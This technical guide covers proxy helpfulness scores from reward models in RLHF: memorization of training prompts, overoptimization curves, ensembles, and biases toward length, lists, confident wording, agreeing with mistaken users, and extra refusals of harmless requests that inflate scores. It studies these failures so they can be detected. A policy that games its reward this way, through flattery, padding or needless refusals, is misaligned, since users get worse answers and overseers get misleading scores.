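Every five steps, the researchers had the policy answer the Arena-Hard v2 prompts and scored the answers with the Skywork model. The policy wasn't training on those prompts, so the curve could show whether its gains from training on HH-RLHF carried over to very different requests. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29. For the judged evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314.

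| Arena-Hard v2 win rate | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |

The curve came from the same reward model that training optimized against, so a rise was expected and would have been weak evidence of better answers. The win rates judged by Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence because that model played no part in this stage's reward. But they cover only the beginning and end of the stage, so they can't show whether iteration 29 was better than iteration 20, or whether win rates measured throughout the stage would have followed the same curve.

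The lack of a fixed zero point in the scores may also have affected training. Chang and colleagues reduced the reward for overlong answers, but only if the raw score was positive. Whether a score is positive depends partly on the prompt offset, so two overlong answers of the same length and quality could be treated differently because they responded to different prompts. Penalizing every overlong answer would avoid this.

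The finished model's creative-writing win rate rose by more than 14 points but was still below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, the chat model that the base model's developer had released. Even an accurate curve of changes would not have shown this shortfall.

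## Scoring on the reward model's own training prompts

A team that has trained a reward model on 18,000 ranked prompts already has a large and varied set of prompts, and the quickest way to get a helpfulness curve is to have every checkpoint answer them. Subtracting the starting checkpoint's scores from each later checkpoint's removes some of the errors that arise because the reward model has memorized the prompts, since those errors affect both scores. Other errors grow during training, because the reward model may also have memorized particular responses, and the policy may start to write responses like them.

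### Which errors cancel

The score of a response to a training prompt has three parts:

score = score if the prompt had been held out + c(prompt) + m(prompt, response)

The error c is the same for every response to a prompt, while m depends on the response. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's removes c but leaves any change in m.

If the reward model has seen the prompt but nothing like the policy's response, most of the error is probably in c. The prompt offset doesn't affect the training loss, so training doesn't push the reward model to score familiar prompts higher. If their scores rise anyway, they should rise for both checkpoints. Having seen the prompt also does little to help the reward model judge an unfamiliar response. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on other models' responses, such as those in Nectar, can't be expected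 to judge the target model's responses well. But that is ordinary inaccuracy, which new prompts would not remove.

The error m matters when the policy's response resembles one from the rankings. Suppose a training prompt was a request for a polite way to decline an invitation, and the top-ranked response opened with thanks and gave two sample messages. A reward model that memorized this ranking might add a point to any response with the same layout and wording. If the share of the policy's responses that resemble a memorized top-ranked response grows from 15% to 45% during training, the average score rises by 0.30 even if the answers are no better.

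Scoring on the reward model's training prompts can also give the safety team a false alarm. Developers have trained many open chat models on public preference data, so the team's policy may already write like the top-ranked responses in Nectar or UltraFeedback. Safety training could move it away from that style, and its score would then fall more on those prompts than on new ones.

If the policy also trains on these prompts or their top-ranked responses, m will probably grow, because the policy is learning to write what the reward model has memorized. The policy may also actually improve more on these prompts than on others, in which case even a perfect reward model would measure a larger gain than users will notice. The prompts used for scoring therefore have to be new to both the policy and the reward model.

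### What reward models memorize

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on memorization in reward models. It uses two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, with responses from 21 chat models. The subset of Community Alignment used in the paper has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, with all responses from one Llama model.

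For each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model with one billion parameters on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. This allowed them to calculate the pair's counterfactual memorization:

average P(correct order), models trained on the pair − average P(correct order), models not trained on it

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. If models trained on a pair give the correct order a probability of 0.95 and models not trained on it give 0.60, the pair's memorization is 0.35. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, training on the pair made little difference, and its memorization is only 0.02.

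Most pairs were easy, with high probabilities whether or not the models had trained on them. Strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers labeled the responses for 84 features, added information about the users and the chat models, and fitted a small neural network to predict memorization. They found three patterns.

First, training on a pair helped most when the user had a strong preference. The reward models memorized clear cases more than close ones, which is surprising because general rules might be enough for the clear ones. With PRISM, the training method may explain part of this, because the loss included a term that required a larger score difference for pairs with a stronger preference. The researchers didn't use such a term for Community Alignment, but they found the same pattern there.

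The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how the data was collected. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which chat models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to score responses from certain chat models higher, mostly the ones users also preferred, and memorized cases in which users chose a less popular model's response. In Community Alignment, they memorized the preferences of users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

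Finally, the reward models relied too much on simple cues. On unseen pairs, they favored longer and more complex responses and ones that complied with the request. They had to memorize the exceptions, such as a short response ranked above a long one or a refusal ranked above an answer.

The exceptions could affect the safety team. If the ranker preferred refusals to some sensitive but harmless requests in the training data, the reward model may have memorized those rankings. A checkpoint that starts refusing such requests could then keep a high score on the training prompts but lose points on new ones, where the reward model usually scores compliance higher.

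Scoring on new prompts does not keep the reward models from using length and writing style as cues, since they did so even more on unseen pairs than on memorized ones.

The experiment, though, measured how well reward models rank pairs of existing responses, whereas a proxy score depends on how they score a new policy's responses. A reward model could memorize that response A beat response B and still score a new response C without bias. The researchers also held out each user's prompts, responses and preferences together, so the results don't distinguish memorizing a prompt from memorizing its responses. All the labels came from people, and Verhoeven and colleagues leave reward models trained on a language model's rankings to future work.

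They also trained for three passes through the data to study memorization, so a team that stops after one pass should see less memorization than they did. One pass also gave better reward models, with validation accuracy of 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 69% after three. A larger reward model might memorize slightly more, since memorization rose a little when they repeated the PRISM experiment with three billion parameters, though the patterns stayed the same.

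### One pass or several

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern earlier, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and held out 10% of the data for validation. During the first pass, performance on the training and validation data improved almost together. In later passes, it kept improving on the training data but stalled or fell on the validation data.

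Another of their results suggests that a reward model may memorize little of its training data in a single pass, which was their standard recipe. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the score differences. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average still favored the response labeled as worse. Many of those labels were probably wrong, and the reward models had evidently not memorized them.

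But the number of passes can be higher than it looks if a team scatters the pairs from each ranking through the data, as the InstructGPT researchers did at first.

The curves also show what Wang and colleagues call reward inflation. As training went on, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses rose, jumping visibly at the end of a pass, while the gap between them hardly changed. This inflation is harmless as long as the team scores every checkpoint with the same version of the reward model.

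### How a policy comes to write remembered responses

The error grows only if the policy moves toward the remembered responses, and some training methods are much more likely to cause this than others. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on 6,554 synthetic Python examples. They counted an example as memorized if the trained model reproduced the missing code almost exactly and a control model that had never seen the example did not.

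| How the policy met the examples | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning directly on them | 17.6% |
| Training directly on preferences (IPO, a relative of DPO) | 18–20% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on them | 0.9% |

The figures cover the part of the data with ordinary code, and the preference-trained policies were different models from the other two, so only the large gap between the last row and the others is informative. A reward model gives the policy one number per response, which is too little to teach it the exact text. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked responses, or running DPO on the rankings, exposes the policy to the text itself.

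Later training doesn't necessarily erase this exposure. When Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples and then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on them, 43% to 47% of the memorized examples remained memorized. A team should therefore check whether any earlier stage of the policy's training used the same data as the reward model, including stages run by the developer of the starting model.

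The researchers also compared reward models that had trained on the examples with one that had not. The models that had trained on them clearly separated good code from bad, while the other model's scores for good and bad code overlapped almost completely. This large difference is not necessarily due to memorization, because "good" in this part of the data meant that the code contained an invented file path with personal details, such as a user's name. A reward model trained on other data could not have learned that rule, and one that had learned it could apply it to new examples without having memorized any old ones. To measure memorization, the researchers would have needed to test the models on new examples that followed the same rule.

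A policy may raise its score by picking up only the layout, tone or typical opening of the responses, which these tests for near-exact copies would miss. The 0.9% figure is therefore less reassuring about a proxy score than about privacy, the subject of the study.

### A case with one shared dataset

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, the small study that used a ready-made reward model as a monitor, comes close to this kind of reuse. It trained its versions of OPT-350M on HH-RLHF and tested them on 100 prompts from the same dataset. The reward model that scored their responses had also been trained on HH-RLHF, among other data.

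However, the test prompts came from the dataset's test split, and the paper does not state which split the reward model was trained on. If its developers used only the training split, the test prompts were new to it. It is therefore unclear whether the reward model had seen the test prompts, but the policy, the reward model and the test all depended on one dataset.

The table shows the results for the 50 prompts that tested helpfulness. The study counted a response as helpful if it scored above −2.

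| Version of OPT-350M | Average score | Counted as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.89 | 22% |
| DPO | −2.35 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred responses | −1.32 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | −1.15 | 66% |

The original model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant responses, so a good part of the improvement must be real. But fine-tuning also taught the policy to write like the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a style the reward model had learned to score highly. New prompts from the same dataset don't separate the two effects. Scoring the saved responses with a reward model not trained on HH-RLHF would take little compute and show how much of the gain remains.

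The last version's lead over the previous one is weak evidence in any case. With 50 prompts, a difference of ten percentage points is only about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

### The split-half test

A team that has trained its own reward model can measure the effect of reuse directly.

1. Split the reward model's training prompts at random into halves A and B, keeping duplicates and turns of the same conversation together.
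2. Train one reward model on each half, with the same settings and number of passes.
3. Have the starting checkpoint and a later one answer 1,000 prompts from each half.
4. Score every response with both reward models.
5. Put the scores on a common scale, using ranked responses to prompts that neither reward model trained on. Stretch one model's scores until the differences between responses to the same prompt have the same spread under both models, then shift them until the averages match.
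6. For each checkpoint, average the scores from the reward model that trained on the prompt, then average those from the other one.

The two averages cover exactly the same responses, so a difference between them can't come from easier prompts or better answers. Each reward model also scores both halves of the prompts, one seen in training and the other held out, so a model that gives slightly higher scores overall raises both averages equally.

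The result might look like this:

| | Starting checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen-prompt score | 1.20 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Held-out score | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The starting difference of 0.15 cancels when the team subtracts the starting scores. But the difference has grown by 0.30, so reuse accounts for 0.30 of the 0.70 gain. If this extra gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 2,000 prompts, its standard error is about 0.03, so it is far too large to be noise from the choice of prompts. Chance differences between two training runs of a reward model add some uncertainty, which the team can check by repeating the test with another random split.

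The remaining 0.40 isn't necessarily an improvement in helpfulness, because both reward models learned from the same ranker and share its biases. If the policy also trained on these prompts, part of the 0.40 may not carry over to other prompts. The team can check this by measuring the gain on prompts that are new to both the policy and the reward models. If that gain is only 0.25, the other 0.15 probably comes from the policy having trained on the original prompts, although measuring such a small difference reliably would take a few thousand prompts.

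Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies to maximize one model's score while tracking the other's. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the independent model's score was always lower. They caution that the test isn't conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. The gap between the scores also combines memorization with the effects of training a policy against a reward model, so a reward model used only for monitoring might show a much smaller gap.

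The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used one reward model to pick the best of several random responses and scored them again with a second model trained on separate data. On HH-RLHF, the two models' scores diverged only with many responses to choose from. On SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, they diverged with about four. Picking the highest score favors responses that the first model scores too high, so this comparison doesn't measure memorization alone either. Still, the difference between datasets is a good reason not to borrow another project's estimate and subtract 0.30 everywhere.

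Another check needs only one reward model. If the team set aside its held-out prompts at random, it can compare the average gain on 1,000 of them with the gain on 1,000 training prompts. This check is less precise because the responses differ as well as the prompts. With a spread of 2.2 in the score changes, as in the earlier example of two checkpoints with a correlation of 0.90, the standard error would be about 0.10, so the team could detect a reuse effect of 0.30 but not one of 0.10.

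### Reducing the effect

The two reward models from the split-half test can also produce a proxy score from all 18,000 prompts without either model scoring a prompt it trained on. The team scores the prompts in half A with the model trained on half B, and vice versa. The policy still must not have trained on any of these prompts.

Each reward model is trained on only half the data, so it will probably be a little less accurate. Splitting the prompts into five parts and training five reward models, each on a different four, reduces this loss of accuracy but takes more compute. Scoring takes about the same compute either way, because each response still needs only one score.

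Another approach is to train a reward model that generalizes better. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the problem that the new last layer of a reward model begins with random weights. Training it can damage what the older layers learned as part of a chat model. Their method, GRM, keeps the original last layer next to the new one and continues to train it on producing text:

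total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text-generation loss

The weight α sets how much the second task counts. The simplest version, which trains the original layer to produce the preferred responses, was also the most reliable. The table gives its accuracy with a reward model of two billion parameters. Only the first of the three test sets comes from the same collection as the training data.

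| Test set | Standard, 400,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs | Standard, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 73.0 |

GRM helped most on unfamiliar data, and its advantage on all three test sets was larger when there were fewer training pairs. A team with 18,000 prompts and four responses to each has about 108,000 pairs, so it could reasonably hope for a gain of a few points.

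Yang and colleagues didn't test whether GRM makes scores on old prompts more trustworthy, and its higher accuracy on new pairs doesn't prove that it does. The method could even make those scores less trustworthy, because training a model to produce the preferred responses is a good way to make it memorize them. A team that wants to use GRM for this purpose should run the split-half test with and without it.

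### When reuse is acceptable

Reusing training prompts is easiest to justify when prompts are scarce, for example in a specialist field or a language with few users. Otherwise, having more prompts is a weak reason to reuse them, because a team with real users can usually collect another thousand prompts without ranked responses for almost nothing.

Using more prompts also reduces only the noise, not the error from reusing training prompts. With the same spread of 2.2, the standard error is 0.10 for 500 held-out prompts and less than 0.02 for 18,000 seen prompts. But if reuse adds 0.30 to the measured gain, the estimate from the seen prompts is off by about three times the typical error of the held-out estimate. The seen prompts are more accurate only if reuse adds less than about 0.10, and the team can't know that without testing for it.

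The argument from cancellation is stronger. It should hold reasonably well if the reward model made one pass through the data, neither the policy nor its starting model trained on that data, and the policy changes little during the run. A result from Bai and colleagues weakly supports it. They trained policies on 137,000 prompts from the reward model's own data and 369,000 new ones written by a language model, and the policies learned about equally efficiently from both kinds. If the reward model treated familiar prompts very differently, the efficiency would probably have differed visibly, though this is a loose comparison.

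Reusing the reward model's training prompts is also tolerable for rough monitoring, where the team only wants to notice if something breaks. If a checkpoint starts refusing a tenth of harmless requests, its score should fall sharply on both the training prompts and new ones. The drop might even be clearer on the training prompts if their rankings put refusals last. The team would then confirm the drop on new prompts before acting on it.

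Comparing policies with different training histories is much riskier. Suppose one policy was fine-tuned on the reward model's top-ranked responses and gains 0.70 on seen prompts but 0.40 on held-out ones. Another was trained on unrelated data and gains 0.55 on seen prompts and 0.50 on held-out ones. Scoring on seen prompts would rank the first policy higher even though the second gains more on held-out prompts, and adding more seen prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The same can happen within one run if the team changes the training data halfway through or compares an early checkpoint with one from after a DPO stage on the same rankings.

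## What raises the score without raising helpfulness

Held-out prompts keep a policy from benefiting from what the reward model memorized, but they don't correct the reward model's general mistakes, such as scoring a padded answer above a concise one. How much these mistakes inflate a proxy score depends partly on how strongly the team's decisions or training method favor policies that score well.

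### Five uses, from safest to riskiest

1. **Watching the score.** Nothing in training depends on it, so the reward model's mistakes matter only if training happens to move the policy toward them.
2. **Choosing among checkpoints.** The team keeps the highest scorer, which is partly the luckiest one.
3. **Tuning settings.** The team compares runs with different data or learning rates. There are more candidates and they differ more, so one may win because it suits a quirk of the reward model.
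4. **Training the policy on another reward model built from the same rankings.** The score looks like an outside check, but the two reward models share many mistakes.
5. **Training the policy on the same reward model.** Any mistake that raises the score becomes something for the policy to learn.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fine-tuned 25 small reward models on the same preference data, starting from five separately pretrained copies of one language model. All 25 were about equally accurate on validation data. But when one model picked the best of several answers, the others scored its picks lower than it did. The gap was larger for models from a different pretrained copy, so models from the same copy as the one choosing were overstating the quality of its picks.

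They also trained policies on these reward models and evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. As a second evaluator, they prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to act as a judge. They found more cases in which heavy training had made the answers worse when they used PaLM 2. A second reward model built from the team's own rankings can therefore miss part of the problem.

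### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints that are equally helpful and whose scores differ only by independent noise. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint's score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. If the standard error is 0.10, the team will report an improvement of about 0.15 that doesn't exist.

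| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, so going from 20 checkpoints to 200 tuning runs adds less than one standard error. Noise shared by all candidates, such as an unlucky set of answers from the starting checkpoint, shifts their scores together, so it doesn't affect the choice.

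If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. When quality and noise both follow bell curves, the share of the lead that is real is, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average candidate should reflect higher quality. If the standard deviation of true quality is three times that of the noise, 90% of the lead should.

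Scoring the winner again on prompts not used to choose it removes the inflation from lucky prompts and answers. A quirk in the reward model will still inflate the score, because it affects the new prompts too.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against each. The gold model then scored the policies' answers.

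They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy's with the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as it favors answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

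best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the reward model's mistakes outweigh it. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which would take more than 20 million answers per prompt. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

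The small reward models' scores kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a team that plots only the proxy score would see no sign that the gold score had peaked.

Larger reward models and more data both delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't raise the gold score, but four times as much new data helped substantially. The usual remedy, a penalty on the KL divergence, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

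The curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Running DPO on the reward model's rankings therefore belongs with the fourth use above, even if the team thinks it is using the reward model only for monitoring.

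The 2022 experiment left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises that score by only about 10%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

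A model produces the gold score in both experiments. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want, for example when they pick an answer that only looks right. Real overoptimization could therefore be worse than these curves show.

### Ensembles and GRAM

One remedy is to use several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. It deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a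 single reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Their ensembles helped, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some faults survived because every member had them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves why this happens. Averaging more reward models brings the result closer to that of a perfect one if their errors cancel on average, but adding models doesn't remove the errors they share. The paper also shows that the loss from using an imperfect reward model grows exponentially as its errors get larger or the KL penalty gets weaker.

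Using an ensemble for monitoring takes little compute because the team can rescore saved answers. The team should first subtract each reward model's score for the starting checkpoint's answer, because each model has its own offset for each prompt, which makes the lowest of several raw scores nearly meaningless. It can then put the differences on a common scale and plot one curve per reward model. If the curves separate, the policy has probably started producing answers that at least one of the models scores unreliably. The reward models may still share a mistake even if the curves stay together.

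Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, changed the reward model instead. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads two responses to a prompt and predicts the letter of the better one. They first trained it to write pairs of responses, without telling it which was better, and then trained it on preferences. They also softened the labels, counting the preferred response as 90% right instead of 100%. With the same preference data and eight-billion-parameter base model, GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench, against 74.1% for an ordinary reward model and 80.0% for a plain generative one.

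They then used each reward model to choose among answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and had a separately trained reward model grade the choices. For the ordinary and plain generative reward models, the grades began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 answers per prompt. The decline was smaller with GRAM.

GRAM scores a response by comparing it with a reference, in both orders. The starting checkpoint's answer would be a natural reference for a helpfulness curve. The score would then be the probability that the current checkpoint's answer wins, with no prompt offset. The team would have to process both answers twice at every checkpoint.

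### When the gold score turned down in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 show what overoptimization looks like with newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The gold model was an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

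In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the advantage is positive, training makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A small error in the reward can therefore reverse the direction of the update. Ono and colleagues calculated how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip each sign:

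size of the advantage / distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average

The method gives less weight to answers whose sign would flip easily, and can reverse the least reliable updates. The table shows win rates against human-written answers, as judged by the gold model.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
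| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Ordinary training made both policies worse on general instructions, which are closest to what a helpfulness score is meant to cover, but it greatly improved the larger policy's summaries. The researchers chose each method's settings by gold win rate, so all the trained results are probably slightly inflated.

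For the Pythia 1B summaries, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the reward model's score kept rising. (Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so this figure isn't comparable with GRAM's 3.) Meanwhile, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest answers fell toward 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy on rankings collected before training would not have shown this drop. A team that trains on its reward model should have the ranker order new answers from late checkpoints and measure the reward model's accuracy on those rankings.

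Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. It labeled the training data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These smaller judges then supervised policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. After each batch of new stories, the policy was trained on the judge's choices with DPO. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately.

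With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the version at the peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. With this judge, the larger policies peaked earlier, the 8-billion one at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. Larger judges delayed the decline. The 4-billion policy peaked at step 460 with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and at step 440 with a 14-billion one.

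In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence from its starting point as a smaller one. The other result is measured in training steps, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But a number of steps that was safe for a small trial model may be too many for the full-sized one.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the gold judge rated the policies trained with judges that answered immediately higher. Among versions of one reasoning judge, the one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. High accuracy on held-out rankings therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable when a policy is trained against it.

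High gold ratings also coincided with a loss of variety. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Anyone who reads 20 answers in a row will notice the repetition, but scoring each answer separately can't detect it.

### Length

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the relation between length and score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, and some of the correlation reflects real information that a correction should keep.

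Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's small preference for length into a large effect. In the summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues used for training, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of reward models, the policy's summaries were twice as long as before. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. A sharp change in length in either direction therefore deserves attention.

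The least a team should do is plot the average answer length beside the score. If both rise together, it can fit a line across the prompts:

score change = a + b × change in length

The intercept a estimates the gain for answers of unchanged length. Like length control in AlpacaEval 2, the correction can also remove a real improvement if the extra text was useful.

Another check is to compare only answers of similar length, as *SERL* (2025) does in its training method. The team could draw four answers per prompt from each of two checkpoints and score the pair closest in length, leaving out prompts where the closest pair differs by more than 10%. If the overall gain is 0.40 but the gain on matched pairs is 0.10, most of the improvement came with extra length. The team would still need the full score, because short refusals rarely have a match and would be left out of the comparison.

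Penalizing long answers in training, as the Rufus-Air team did, is not a complete solution. In the 2024 experiments with DPO, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to others.

### Formatting and confident wording

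Lists are the clearest example of a formatting effect. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. The rankings showed no preference for lists, so checking them for bias would not have predicted the problem.

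Simple counts are enough to monitor formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five style cues, including length in characters and the number of paragraph breaks. A team can also track the share of answers with lists, headings or bold text, and plot all these measures beside the score.

To measure how much formatting raises the score, the team can remove heading and bold markers from a few hundred saved answers and score them again. The words stay the same, so any drop comes from the formatting. If the new checkpoint's scores fall by 0.25 and the starting checkpoint's fall by 0.05, formatting accounts for about 0.20 of the gain. Lists are harder to test this way, because turning a list into a paragraph may make the answer harder to follow.

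Confident wording can also raise the score without making an answer more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which reward models scored an otherwise identical response higher when it ended with a higher stated confidence. Reward models can also score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. A team can test for this by adding a sentence such as "I am 95% sure of this" to saved answers and measuring how much the scores change.

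### Agreement with the user

A policy can also gain points by agreeing with users who are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for this and found a statistically significant bias toward agreement in all of them, though it was much weaker in the four newer ones. The bias may barely show on ordinary prompts, because most don't include a mistaken opinion.

The test in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is easy to adapt. For each prompt in which the user states something false, the paper compares the average reward-model scores of 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user. The main result is the share of prompts on which the agreeing answers had the higher average. A team with 200 such prompts could manage with eight answers of each kind, which would take 3,200 reward-model scores, and could run the test before training begins.

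The policy needs its own check, because a biased reward model distorts the score curve only if the policy's behavior changes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) asks models to evaluate the same text after the user says they like it or dislike it. If a later checkpoint's assessment depends more on the user's opinion than the starting checkpoint's did, the policy has become more agreeable, whatever its score.

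### The ranker's own style

Instructions don't always remove a ranker's biases. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the language model Gemma compared responses under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages flattering the user. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted grades for separate qualities. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the model rewarded behavior the constitution discourages. An ordinary reward model has no separate weights to inspect, so this problem would have stayed hidden.

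The creative-writing experiment gives an idea of how much a shared origin can matter. The gold judge and the smaller judges were all Qwen3 models, and the smaller ones had learned from the gold judge's labels. The gold judge rated policies trained with judges that answered at once above those trained with reasoning judges, by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in another (win rates of about 69% and 82%). A larger Qwen3 model that hadn't supplied any labels preferred the higher-rated policies' stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second. Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive because the samples are small and the second judge followed different instructions, but the lead was clearly smaller with the new evaluator.

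The best way to check whether a gain reflects the ranker's taste in style is to rescore the saved answers with a reward model that has a different base model and was trained on rankings from another ranker or from people. Changing only the base model isn't enough, because both reward models would still have learned the first ranker's preferences. If the gain shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15 on a common scale, much of the original gain probably depended on those preferences.

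### Refusals

When the rankings reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, extra refusals can raise the average score. Suppose a set has 100 dangerous prompts and 400 ordinary ones. During safety training, the average score rises by 2.0 on the dangerous prompts and falls by 0.4 on the ordinary ones, because the policy now refuses 40 of the ordinary prompts and loses 4 points each time. The overall average still rises by 0.08, which the team would see as a slight improvement in helpfulness.

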